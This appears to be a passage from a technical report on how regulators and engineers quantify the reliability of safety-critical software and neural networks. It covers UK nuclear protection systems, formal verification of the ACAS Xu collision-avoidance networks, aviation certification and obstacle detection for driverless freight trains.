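This weakness is easy to fix. Another 300 tests of the rare class reduce the worst-case increase from 40-fold to about 2.3-fold, and 300 more for every class remove it. But engineers can add tests only for classes they have thought of. For a reactor, they can work from a list of possible initiating faults, but nobody has a complete list of the ways a photograph can confuse a neural network.

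EDF, which runs Britain's nuclear power stations, now also tests smaller devices statistically. *Black Box Testing for Functional Safety* (Kuball, 2024) includes the example of a set of motor protection relays. Testing them cost about £50,000 to £70,000 and supported a failure probability below 10⁻² with high confidence.

Another example is a device that raises an alarm when strain changes too quickly. It failed some of its tests because an undocumented feature rounded a time setting down to the nearest five seconds. EDF changed the configuration and ran a fresh set of tests, and the device passed them all. More than 3,000 tests of about a minute each take roughly 50 hours, so finding this fault was probably worth the effort even without the reliability figure.

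### How much reliability software may claim

Under ONR's guide for inspectors, an operator should generally claim a failure probability no better than about 3 × 10⁻¹ for a computer-based system, which means the system may fail on nearly one demand in three. A lower claim needs a robust justification, normally through the two strands. The 2008 edition put this default at "the order of" 10⁻¹ and interpreted that as 0.3. The current edition, from December 2023, states 0.3 directly so that claims of around 10⁻¹ clearly fall under the two-strand rules. The guide's next major review is due in December 2026.

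The guide sorts systems into three classes by their importance to safety. These are the claims ONR associates with each class, all at 95% to 99% confidence:

| Class | Development techniques ONR initially expects | Usual claim per demand | Best claim per demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most important) | SIL 4 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
| 2 | SIL 2 | 10⁻² | 10⁻³ |
| 3 | SIL 1 | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻² |

The probability of failure on demand claimed for any single computer-based safety system should be no lower than 10⁻⁴, even though the SIL 4 band extends to 10⁻⁵. This limit is a judgement about current methods, and ONR would consider a lower figure if software engineering improved enough to support one.

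Faster testing alone would not justify claiming a lower probability of failure. Claiming 10⁻⁵ with 99% confidence requires about 460,000 failure-free tests, which would take less than a year at one minute each. But the claim would be wrong if the tests omitted a kind of event that made up one in 50,000 demands and always made the software fail. At that level, the engineers' knowledge of what could happen matters more than the number of tests.

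### Why Sizewell B has a second protection system

Sizewell B's protection systems together needed a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ per demand, a thousand times lower than the lowest figure accepted for software. ONR's guide gives the typical split as 10⁻³ for the computers and 10⁻⁴ for the secondary system. Multiplying the two was acceptable because the secondary system was simple hardware, unlikely to fail for the same reasons as the software.

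The secondary system could leave out the rarer faults because the computers alone gave enough protection against them. If a fault happens once a year, protection with a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ fails to stop it once in ten million years. If a fault happens once in 10,000 years, the computers achieve the same rate alone with a failure probability of 10⁻³.

If the second system is also a computer, with software from a different team, multiplying the two systems' failure probabilities may greatly underestimate the chance that both fail. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2012), in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, explain why with an idea from earlier work by Eckhardt and Lee, that some demands are harder to program for than others. Suppose 1% of demands are hard, and each team's program has a 10% chance of failing on a hard demand and never fails on an easy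 one. Each program then has a failure probability of 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻³. Multiplying these probabilities gives a 10⁻⁶ chance that both fail on a given demand. The actual chance is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴, a hundred times as high, even though neither team copied anything from the other.

In several experiments, programs from separate teams also tended to fail together more often than independence would predict, though having two was still better on average than having one. If the teams were forced to use different methods, their programs might in theory fail together less often than independence would predict, provided that what was hard for one team was easy for the other. Littlewood and Povyakalo doubt that anyone could be certain of having achieved this for a particular pair of programs.

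They also describe a real two-channel system that needed a failure probability of 10⁻⁶. The engineers multiplied claims of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻², and argued that both figures were cautious enough to make up for some dependence between the channels. Littlewood and Povyakalo objected that nobody had measured the caution or the dependence, so nobody could know whether the caution was enough.

Their alternative asks the assessor for a probability $d$ that the channels are worse than independent. In the worst case, the pair is then no better than its better channel. With channel failure probabilities $p_A \le p_B$, this gives

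$$P(\text{both fail}) \le (1-d)\,p_A p_B + d\,p_A.$$

If each channel has a failure probability of 10⁻³ and the assessor has 10% doubt that the two probabilities can safely be multiplied, the limit for the pair is about 10⁻⁴. This is a hundred times worse than the 10⁻⁶ that multiplying would give.

If the two channels are tested together and the pair never fails in 2,000 demands, the limit drops to about 2 × 10⁻⁵. But to support a claim of 10⁻⁶ with channels at 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, an assessor with 10% doubt needs 43,667 failure-free tests, while one with 1% doubt needs 1,055. Most of the difficulty therefore lies in choosing $d$, and there is little evidence to guide that choice. In one experiment, researchers could not reject the hypothesis that the programs in a pair were "no worse than independent" for 139 of 162 pairs, which suggests a doubt of about 14%, but the programs were not comparable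 to real protection software.

ONR still treats the independence of two complex computer systems as an open question. When a plant needs better than 10⁻⁴ and a failure could cause a large radioactive release, ONR expects a simple hardware system as the second line of protection. It may accept two different computer systems as a special case, after an independent assessment of everything that could make them fail together.

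### The limits of testing

Two papers from 1993 explained why this problem gets much worse at the failure rates that some industries want. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered targets such as 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. Showing at 95% confidence that a system meets this target takes about three billion failure-free hours, or 342 years with 1,000 copies running day and night. Models that predict future reliability from the rate at which testers find bugs also require too much testing.

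Butler and Finelli also rejected the argument that two programs, each with a failure rate high enough to test, could together reach the target. That argument assumes that the programs fail independently, and checking this at such low rates means counting joint failures, which again takes far too long.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If an assessor starts with no firm belief about a program's failure rate and watches it run for 1,000 hours without failing, the assessor can give it only about an even chance of running for another 1,000. To end up confident in a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ after any practical amount of testing, the assessor must have been nearly confident at the start. They considered possible sources of that initial confidence, including good development practice, experience with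 similar systems and mathematical proof, but found none strong enough to justify it.

Neither paper shows that Sizewell B's figure of 10⁻³ failures per demand is unreasonable, because engineers can simulate the few thousand demands needed to test it. For software that runs continuously, the British safety consultancy Adelard points out that reliability is hard to demonstrate by testing even at SIL 2, where the weakest permitted system fails dangerously about once a century. Bayesian methods can reduce the testing needed, but only by relying on other evidence.

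### Nuclear regulators turn to AI

ONR began studying AI well before any British plant operator wanted to put it in a protection system. In 2021, researchers working for ONR found its basic safety principles sound but thought its more detailed guidance would need interpretation before anyone could apply it to machine learning. In 2023, ONR held trial discussions with industry about two uses of AI. In September 2024, it published joint principles with the American and Canadian nuclear regulators, which cover existing engineering practice, human factors, system architecture, management over a system's life and documentation of the assurance case. The principles also classify AI uses by how much autonomy the AI has and how serious its failure would be. ONR has since contributed to the first AI exercise of RegLab, a project of the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency that brings regulators and industry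 together to examine new technology.

ONR commissioned two further reports from Adelard, both dated March 2026. According to Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), engineers struggle to list the hazards of AI, and testers cannot always tell a failure from a correct answer, because AI lacks an exact specification. The report therefore recommends analysing the whole system before the AI component, and looks for uses in which the rest of the system can accommodate an AI whose reliability is uncertain. It mostly leaves aside AI that keeps learning during operation, because someone would have to show that every possible change in its behaviour was safe.

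Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) rates risk in two ways. By autonomy, the risk is low for AI that informs or advises (unless it could mislead operators about a critical decision), medium for AI with limited control and high for fully autonomous AI. By consequence, it depends on what a failure would do to the plant's safety functions and on whether anyone would notice:

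| | No impact on safety functions | Minor impact | Significant impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors or staff can detect the failure | Low | Low | Medium |
| They cannot detect it | Low | Medium | High |

Adelard left how often failures occur out of its ratings, because this may be very hard to estimate when an AI receives inputs unlike its training data. The ratings can therefore help a regulator decide which systems to examine most closely, but not whether a system is safe enough.

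The route map would introduce AI in stages, beginning with uses that barely affect safety, such as predicting when parts need maintenance. It would then move to functions that other equipment can keep within safe limits, such as an AI trip backed up by a conventional one. Adelard mentions "a modest integrity claim on reliability" at this stage but gives no number. Safety-critical uses would come later. Adelard expects the first low-integrity systems within one to five years.

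ONR's guide to computer-based systems gives a rough idea of what "modest" could mean, if ONR applies it to neural networks as it does to other software. The default claim would be a failure probability of 0.3 per demand. At best, an AI trip that met this figure would handle about two demands in three, leaving the rest to the conventional trip behind it. An operator could not combine three such systems and claim 0.3³, or 0.027, because ONR limits the combined claim for several low-integrity systems to about 0.1.

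An AI component might earn a claim of 0.1, or perhaps 0.01, by satisfying the rules for class 3. At 99% confidence, this takes only 44 failure-free tests for 0.1 and 459 for 0.01, though IEC 61508 requires more than 100 in either case. The other evidence would be harder to provide, because production excellence depends on a clear specification, which Adelard found missing for a neural network. A claim of 10⁻⁴ looks unachievable for now because it would also depend on source-code analysis.

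### Welds, sludge and mixed waste

ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (April 2026) describes a seven-month project in which regulators and nuclear companies discussed two uses of computer vision and drafted parts of mock assurance cases. The cases had to support three claims: that the requirements are adequate, that the system meets them at the start, and that it will continue to meet them. ONR found no fundamental reason why either use would be incompatible with existing regulation, but stresses that this is not a formal regulatory position.

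The first use is inspecting X-ray images of welds, where a missed defect could lead to a leak of radioactive material. One AI component would separate images without defects from those with defects, and another would decide which defects need action. A human radiographer would review every image with an actionable defect but only a sample of the rest. The target is the industry's current standard, a 90% probability of detecting an actionable defect, at 95% confidence.

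That target lets the AI miss one serious defect in ten. By the same arithmetic as for the pump trip, the AI could meet it by finding 29 defects out of 29. Even 29 examples of each type may be hard to find, since good manufacturing produces few defects, and ONR raises the possibility of using synthetic images. If the radiographer samples one cleared image in 20, the sampling catches at most one missed defect in 20, so the overall chance of a miss falls only from 10% to 9.5%. The developers left images of normal welds out of both the training and test sets, so their tests cannot measure how often the AI would send a sound weld for rework.

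The second use is sorting and measuring nuclear waste. In one version, an AI component uses video of falling sludge to estimate how runny it is and advises a person how far to fill a storage container. The preliminary target is to characterise at least two drops correctly in every set of three. If the AI is right about 90% of drops and its errors are independent, about one set in 36 will fall short. But errors on three drops of the same sludge under the same lamp are unlikely to be independent, so the real figure could be worse. Sellafield, which would use the system, has published an estimated potential saving of £100 million to £500 million.

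In the other version, AI picks out particular items from mixed waste, a job that people now do by eye. The manual process, which includes a radiation check, has sent no items to the wrong place. The AI detects about 80% of the items it should, and the companies want it to work faster than people without adding errors. A conventional gamma detector would verify the items that the AI identifies. The safety case would still have to explain what happens to the items the AI misses, because the detector would not check them.

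## Neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. A large table gives its preferred manoeuvre in each of millions of situations, so engineers can come close to writing down the right answer for every case, which nobody could do for the weld X-rays in the nuclear trials. Researchers trained neural networks to reproduce this table in far less memory, and the networks became a standard test case for mathematical proof about machine learning.

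### Two gigabytes of table, three megabytes of network

ACAS Xu tracks a nearby aircraft, called the intruder, and gives its own aircraft, the ownship, one of five advisories: clear of conflict, a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, or a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second. The choice depends on seven quantities: the intruder's distance, direction and relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory.

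Instead of writing rules for choosing an advisory, the designers built a probabilistic model of how encounters unfold and had a computer calculate a score for every advisory in every situation. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) report in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that the resulting table filled hundreds of gigabytes. Thinning it out made it 180 times smaller, but it still had 120 million grid points with five scores each, or 2.4 gigabytes at four bytes a score. Older avionics computers need a table smaller than about 120 megabytes, and certifying new computers is slow and expensive.

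The first version was a single neural network that took up 2.4 megabytes. To speed up the calculation, the researchers later replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation. Each network has five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 units, and five outputs, for a total of about 13,300 parameters. Together, the 45 networks take up less than 3 megabytes.

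The compression loses information. The best and second-best advisories often have similar scores, so a small error can swap them. With ordinary training, Julian and colleagues' network reproduced the table's turn advisories only 72–74% of the time. Increasing the penalty for errors that could change the order raised this rate to 90–94%. In simulated encounters, the network did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency, partly because it smooths the jumps between grid points.

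*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the 45 networks with the lookup tables point by point. The networks agreed with the tables on 92–99% of the states that need no manoeuvre, but on only 57–70% of those that need a turn. Some of the disagreement may come from a difference in versions, since these tables have nearly 90 million states for each previous advisory, while Julian and colleagues' table had 120 million in total. Still, a high overall average can hide poor agreement on turns. For example, if 95% of states need no turn, a network that is right on 98% of them and on 60% of the rest is right on 96% overall.

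### How a solver proves a property

Each hidden unit in these networks is either on, passing a positive sum through unchanged, or off, replacing a negative sum with zero. Once every unit's state is known, the network reduces to linear equations, which computers solve easily. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, or about 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check one by one.

An invented network with one input and two hidden units shows how a solver deals with this:

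$$a = \max(0, x), \qquad b = \max(0, 1-x), \qquad y = a + b.$$

Suppose the engineers want to prove that $y$ is at least 1 whenever $x$ is between 0 and 3.

1. The solver encodes each unit as two cases. Unit $b$, for example, is either on, with $x \le 1$ and $b = 1-x$, or off, with $x \ge 1$ and $b = 0$.
2. It takes the input bounds, $0 \le x \le 3$, and adds the opposite of the desired output, $y < 1$. Any solution is a counterexample.
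3. It uses the bounds to remove cases. Because $x$ is never negative, $a$ always equals $x$, so there is no need to consider the case where $a$ is off.
4. It tries both cases for $b$. If $b$ is on, $y = x + (1-x) = 1$, which contradicts $y < 1$. If $b$ is off, $y = x$, which is at least 1, another contradiction.

No case has a solution, so the property holds for every number in the range, including those nobody tested. If the engineers had claimed that $y$ never exceeds 2, the solver would have found a counterexample such as $x = 2.5$, which they could check by running the network on that input.

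*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) made this practical for the ACAS Xu networks by delaying the split into cases. Its solver starts with values that may break some units' on-or-off rules and repairs these violations one at a time. It splits a unit into two cases only after repairing it five times. Splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

They tested ten properties, each on between one and 45 networks:

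| Property | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 1. For a distant, much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | Held on 41 networks, 4 timed out | 110 hours |
| 2. In the same situation, "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | Held on 1, failed on 35 | 23 hours |
| 3. For an intruder straight ahead and approaching, the advisory is not "clear of conflict" | Held on 42 | 8 hours |
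| 4. The same for a slower intruder ahead, moving away | Held on 42 | 3 hours |
| 5. For a near intruder approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | Held on 1 | 5 hours |
| 6. For an intruder far enough away, the advisory is "clear of conflict" | Held on 1 | 50 hours |
| 7. With large vertical separation, there is never a strong turn | Timed out on 1 | – |
| 8. With large vertical separation after "weak left", the advisory is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Failed on 1 | 11 hours |
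| 9. A nearby intruder changes "weak right" to "strong left" | Held on 1 | 28 hours |
| 10. For a far-away intruder, in another network, the advisory is "clear of conflict" | Held on 1 | 6 hours |

The failure on property 8 revealed a discrepancy between the network and the table, which the developers planned to fix by retraining. But after the failures on property 2, they decided that the behaviour was acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory. That may well be right, but a safety case would have to explain why the property was wrong. Otherwise, a reader could suspect that the developers had dropped a requirement because the network failed it.

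These running times have since fallen. In the 2026 edition of an annual competition for verification tools, three tools settled all 186 combinations of property and network, each within a limit of 116 seconds. The property held in 139 combinations and failed in 47 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The best tools calculate a range for each unit's output, layer by layer, on graphics processors. If the final range is too wide to settle the question, they split the problem and try again.

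*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that the competition had eight teams and 25 sets of problems. Eleven teams entered the following year. The 2026 problems include image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters and one with 138 million, although the easiest questions about the largest one involve changing only a single pixel. A network's size is not a reliable measure of how hard it is to verify. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per question, the leading tool failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 questions about six image classifiers that had been trained to be easier to verify. Each question concerned only tiny changes to one picture, whereas an ACAS Xu property can cover every encounter within a range of speeds and distances.

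The tools also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 in the competition's main track gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer and solved 3,164 problems. Rounding is one source of error, because the proofs assume exact arithmetic but computers round. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that, for this reason, their solver could not guarantee correct results. The organisers want every tool to eventually produce a proof that a separate program can check. A reviewer would then have to trust the checker rather than the solver, and the checker can be much simpler.

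### A proved property and a collision

Even if the network satisfies Property 3, two aircraft at the same altitude can still collide. The property covers encounters in which the aircraft are 1,500 to 1,800 feet apart and almost head-on, with the ownship flying at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more. At those speeds they meet in less than a second, and a strong turn moves the ownship sideways by only about 20 feet in that time.

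To prove that the aircraft stays safe, an analysis has to follow the whole loop. The network gives an advisory, the aircraft moves, and the network receives the new positions. This cycle repeats until the two aircraft have passed each other. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, attempted this analysis under generous assumptions, with perfect sensors, an ownship that followed every advisory immediately, and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed.

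They worked backwards from near mid-air collisions, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation. They rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid so they could run the network on each possible input. This divided the collision states into 1,267,200 groups. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and kept only the positions from which the network would have given the required advisory. They repeated this until no earlier positions remained or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet (about ten nautical miles) apart, where the system is not yet active. Reaching that distance meant a complete path to a collision existed.

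The search usually found a collision in less than a minute. Bak and Tran replayed the encounters without rounding, and the aircraft still collided. In one encounter, a slow ownship turned as soon as the intruder came within range but could not get clear. In a more worrying one, the ownship was already moving out of the path of an intruder behind it, and the network turned it back into that path.

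Restricting the ownship's speed to 1,000–1,200 feet per second gave a proof of safety, which took 32 minutes and 3.7 million cases. At 964 feet per second, a collision occurred again. The proof covers only a version of the system that rounds its inputs, and even the lowest speed it covers, about 590 knots, is faster than an airliner normally cruises.

Random simulation would have missed much of this. In batches of 1.5 million encounters, Bak and Tran found an average of 17 collisions between aircraft at the same altitude, or one in 88,000 encounters. When the aircraft were converging vertically, they found about one collision in 21 million encounters, and none of these collisions involved an ownship faster than 343 feet per second. These rates don't describe real flight, because the simulations drew every speed and angle with equal probability. The backward search doesn't measure how often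 the collisions it finds would happen. A newer kind of tool is designed to estimate such probabilities. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) calculates upper and lower bounds on the probability that an ACAS Xu network violates property 2. These bounds depend on the assumed distribution of inputs, so the operational profile matters here as it does in testing.

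Developers often judge collision avoidance by comparing the number of collisions with and without the system. If 100 simulated collisions fall to 12, the system looks excellent, even if two of the 12 happened only because of its advice. The collision in Bak and Tran's second encounter also happened only because of the system's advice. But their results apply to an early prototype and do not show whether the original table would have done better.

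### Using the table as a reference and a fallback

The table can also be used to correct the network's errors in flight. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, ran networks on every grid point of two simplified collision avoidance systems and stored the correct advisory wherever a network was wrong. The software checks these exceptions first and runs the network only if none applies. The best networks reproduced at least 97% of the data. Including the exceptions, the horizontal system shrank almost a thousandfold and the vertical one more than tenfold.

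The combination matches the table at every grid point, but real measurements fall between the points. If the table has entries for 1,000 and 1,200 feet and the intruder is 1,090 feet away, the guarantee applies only if the software rounds the distance to one of those entries before it runs the network. The full tables are up to 10,000 times larger than the ones in this study, so researchers still have to show that the method scales.

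Boniol and colleagues compress the table exactly, without a neural network. They turn it into a diagram of yes-or-no questions about the aircraft's state, in which identical branches are stored only once. One table of nearly 90 million states became a diagram with 483,638 nodes. However, the diagram keeps only the best-scoring advisory for each state, not the scores themselves. ACAS Xu averages the scores over several likely positions of the intruder to allow for sensor error, so the diagram could not simply replace the table in that calculation.

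Both methods show that the system agrees with the table, which is a much stronger specification than ten hand-picked properties. If the table gives bad advice to a slow ownship, the system will give the same advice.

### One in a billion flight hours

Certification of large aircraft starts from the effect of a failure. The worse the effect, the rarer it must be, and the stricter the development process, which has five development assurance levels:

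| Effect of the failure | Highest average probability per flight hour | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Major: injuries, or much more work for the crew | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Minor: slight inconvenience | 10⁻³ | D |
| No effect on safety | No limit | E |

The figure of 10⁻⁹ comes from a rough calculation. Historically, about one serious accident occurred per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these accidents, or 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has around 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the 10⁻⁷ equally among them. The limit therefore applies to each kind of failure, not to the whole aircraft. Regulators also require that no single failure be catastrophic, however unlikely it is.

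Engineers can calculate such probabilities for hardware, but they cannot demonstrate 10⁻⁹ for software by testing. The aviation software standard DO-178C instead sets objectives for planning, tracing, reviewing and testing, with 71 at level A and 26 at level D. Like the technique lists in IEC 61508, these objectives do not establish a failure rate, so the safety case for an airliner combines calculated probabilities for the hardware with a judgement that the software process was good enough.

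Neural networks undermine that judgement. At level A, for example, tests must show that each condition in the code can independently change the outcome of a decision. The code that runs an ACAS Xu network contains hardly any decisions, so a few tests could satisfy this rule but reveal almost nothing about the advisories. Christensen and colleagues cite work showing that conventional processes can accommodate some machine learning up to level C, including a system that recognises runway signs, but they find these processes insufficient above level C.

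### What regulators ask for instead

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposes a process called learning assurance. Engineers draw conventional development as a V that runs from requirements down to code and back up through testing. EASA's version is a W, in which developers specify the data, train the model and verify it, then install it on the aircraft's computer and verify it again. Developers must still trace requirements, but to the operational design domain, the data and the trained model rather than to lines of code.

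According to Christensen and colleagues, EASA's concept paper asks for evidence that the model is stable and robust throughout its operational design domain, including at the edges, and for verification against a formal specification. It also asks for a generalisation bound, a limit on how much worse the model may do on new inputs than on the examples the developers have. Such bounds are loose by aviation standards. With a million independent test cases, a common formula, Hoeffding's inequality, gives

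$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/0.05)}{2 \times 1{,}000{,}000}} \approx 0.0012.$$

At 95% confidence, the true error rate could be 0.12 percentage points higher than the measured one, a margin more than a million times 10⁻⁹. A network for ACAS Xu can avoid this problem if it rounds its inputs to a grid, because the developers can then check every grid point. They can't do the same for a network that detects runways in camera images, because there is no finite table of correct answers to check it against.

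EASA has also overseen a two-year research project by Airbus Protect and two partners to find concrete ways of meeting the agency's objectives. EASA began consulting on general AI specifications in November 2025. As of September 2026, it was moving towards requirements for particular areas of aviation, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026).

A joint standard, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is supposed to provide the detailed engineering process. Its European publisher, EUROCAE, released a draft for comment in August 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). One published argument for an ACAS Xu network with a safety net already follows the draft's learning assurance objectives and uses Goal Structuring Notation. It treats the table as the formal specification, so exact agreement with the table counts as exhaustive testing against the requirements.

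The committee planned to publish the standard in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). That month, EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed it as under development, and Christensen and colleagues called it "forthcoming" in August. EUROCAE has also scheduled a companion document for June 2027 on the standard's gaps for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The ACAS Xu networks are an easier case than reinforcement learning because they learned from a table of answers.

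The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has issued initial guidance. Its 2024 roadmap favours introducing AI gradually, starting with lower-risk uses, and distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that keep learning afterwards. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report in the US transport department's repository on work that ended in 2024, still found uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence. In June 2026, the FAA and EASA agreed to hold regular leadership reviews of certification pathways and flight-deck automation (Ryan, 2026, *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*). A company that wants to fly a neural network before the standard is ready has to negotiate with each regulator over what evidence will be enough.

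## Obstacle detection for driverless freight trains

A driverless freight train must detect people and obstacles, such as fallen trees, on the track. Its detector uses camera images. Engineers cannot check every possible image, as they can check every grid point of ACAS Xu, so they have to estimate how often the detector misses an obstacle and then work out how those misses affect the train's safety. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) did this in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* for freight trains that travel at up to 120 km/h with no staff on board. They concluded that cameras alone could meet the required level of safety.

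### A tolerable hazard rate for each function

For each safety function, European railways set a tolerable hazard rate, which is the highest acceptable number of dangerous failures per hour of operation. These rates fall into the same four bands as the hourly rates in IEC 61508. EN 50126 covers how a railway specifies and demonstrates safety, and EN 50129 covers safety-related electronic systems for signalling.

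For obstacle detection, Gleirscher and colleagues use a tolerable rate of 10⁻⁷ missed obstacles per hour, the least demanding rate in SIL 3, because a freight train collision endangers fewer people than a passenger train collision. At that rate, one train running non-stop could miss an obstacle about once in 1,140 years, and a fleet of 1,000 trains, each running 5,000 hours a year, could miss one every two years. The standards did not yet cover driverless trains, so the figure came from earlier research rather than a regulator.

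Comparing an AI model's accuracy with these hazard rates requires knowing how often obstacles appear, because accuracy is the share of answers that are correct and a hazard rate is the number of failures per hour. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* observes that AI models typically aim for 80–99% accuracy, which it says falls short of these rates. A detector that finds 99% of obstacles misses one every 100 days on average if the train meets an obstacle daily, but one every 1,000 years if it meets one a decade.

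### From a 4% error to a hazard rate

The hazard in the freight calculation is that the detector reports a clear track when an obstacle is present. A stricter definition would also include detecting an obstacle too late, such as spotting a tree 200 metres ahead when the train needs a kilometre to stop.

The proposed detector consists of modules with two channels each. One channel uses a neural network and the other uses conventional image processing, and they have separate cameras, processors and power supplies. If either channel reports an obstacle, so does the module. The module therefore misses an obstacle only when both channels miss it. If each channel misses 4% of obstacles, independently of the other, the module misses

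$$0.04 \times 0.04 = 0.0016.$$

Gleirscher and colleagues also built a Markov model that follows the data through each channel and gives every step a probability of going wrong. They found that the product of the two classification errors determines the result, and that sensor and voting faults hardly affect it.

They assume that the train meets an obstacle, or conditions that spoil the images, twice every 24 hours. A single module then fails dangerously about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ times per hour, over a thousand times the tolerable rate. (The paper prints 6 × 10⁻⁵, a slip that does not affect the final result.) So they combine three modules, and the train brakes unless all three report a clear track:

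$$\frac{2}{24} \times 0.0016^3 \approx 3.4 \times 10^{-10} \text{ per hour}.$$

This is about 300 times lower than the limit.

### What the 4% has to mean

The 4% is an assumption. Gleirscher and colleagues did not expect either kind of channel to get below 2%, judging by published results for similar systems. They propose a test to find the real figure. It is based on the coupon collector's problem, which is to work out how many packets of cereal a child must open to collect every card in a set.

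Two obstacle images belong to the same group if one can change gradually into the other without the network's answer changing on the way. Testers draw random images from a large database until they have drawn at least one from every group, and they repeat this process many times. They then estimate how many draws would probably expose an extra group of obstacles that the network ignores, assuming that the group appears with a certain frequency. If they make that many draws and no such group appears, they conclude that any such group is rarer than they assumed.

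With 50 equally common groups, a tester needs about 225 images on average to draw at least one from each. Ruling out a hidden group that makes up 0.1% of obstacles takes about 3,000 images at 95% confidence, the same number given by the rule for failure-free tests. The grouping does show which parts of the network's behaviour the tests have exercised. Peleska, Brüning and colleagues consider this essential in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), and they developed the method to give an upper confidence limit on the classification error.

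Such a limit matters because the hazard rate rises with the sixth power of the channel error. If a channel misses 40 of 1,000 test obstacles, the 95% confidence interval for its error rate runs from about 2.9% to 5.4%. If both kinds of channel are at the top of that range, the hazard rate is six times the rate at 4%, though still far below the allowed rate.

The test also has to count obstacles rather than images. Suppose a train travelling at 120 km/h needs 1,100 metres to stop, and its camera can first make out a person at 1,200 metres. That leaves three seconds, or 30 images at ten images a second, to detect the person and start braking. If the network missed each image independently with a probability of 4%, it would miss the person in all 30 with a probability of about 10⁻⁴². But suppose 1% of people wear clothes that blend into the background and the network misses them in every image,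 while it misses everyone else in a random 3% of images. The error per image is still about 4%, but the chance of missing a person in all 30 images is 1%.

Gleirscher and colleagues avoid the false figure by counting each obstacle as a single demand. This is cautious if the 4% applies to single images, because the system may detect an obstacle in a later image after missing it in the first. Counting this way also means 30,000 test images from 1,000 encounters count as only 1,000 tests.

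### Misses that all the cameras share

The result is most sensitive to the assumption that the modules fail independently. Changing one input at a time gives these hazard rates:

| Input | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|
| Original values | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Obstacles appear ten times as often | 3.4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Every channel misses 10% instead of 4% | 8.3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1% of each module's misses affect all three modules | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
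| All of each module's misses affect all three | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |

The system could stay within the limit if each channel missed one obstacle in ten, but not if the modules shared 1% of their misses. Fewer than about one in 1,300 of a module's misses can be common to all three modules. Separately built detectors can miss the same obstacles, just as separately written programs can fail on the same inputs. For example, a person in dark clothing at night is hard for any camera to detect.

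Gleirscher and colleagues propose a statistical test of independence between the two channels in a module. For each image, software identifies the pixels that led to each channel's answer, and a chi-squared test checks whether the two sets of pixels are related. If they are, the engineers retrain or redesign the network. This would detect two channels that work in much the same way. But if one channel relied on a person's legs and the other on the outline of the head, the two could pass the test and still both miss the person in the dark.

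Counting joint misses would be more direct, but the limit allows the whole system to miss only about 1.2 obstacles in a million. Showing with 95% confidence that the system meets this limit would require testing it on about 2.5 million separate obstacles without a joint miss.

Adding different types of sensor is more promising. Gleirscher and colleagues suggest radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses and does not need daylight. Heavy snow can still affect a camera and a lidar at the same time, so the safety case would need evidence about conditions that affect several sensors at once.

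The calculation also leaves out false alarms. If each of the six channels processes ten images a second and wrongly reports an obstacle in one image per million, the train brakes unnecessarily about every five hours. *Beyond object identification* (2024), a study of how train drivers judge the risk of collision, warns that braking for every potential obstacle would make operation completely inefficient. A detector also has to distinguish dangerous objects from harmless ones, which may be harder than recognising them. A person waiting on a platform and a person about to step off it can look almost the same.

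### Weighting errors by how often situations occur

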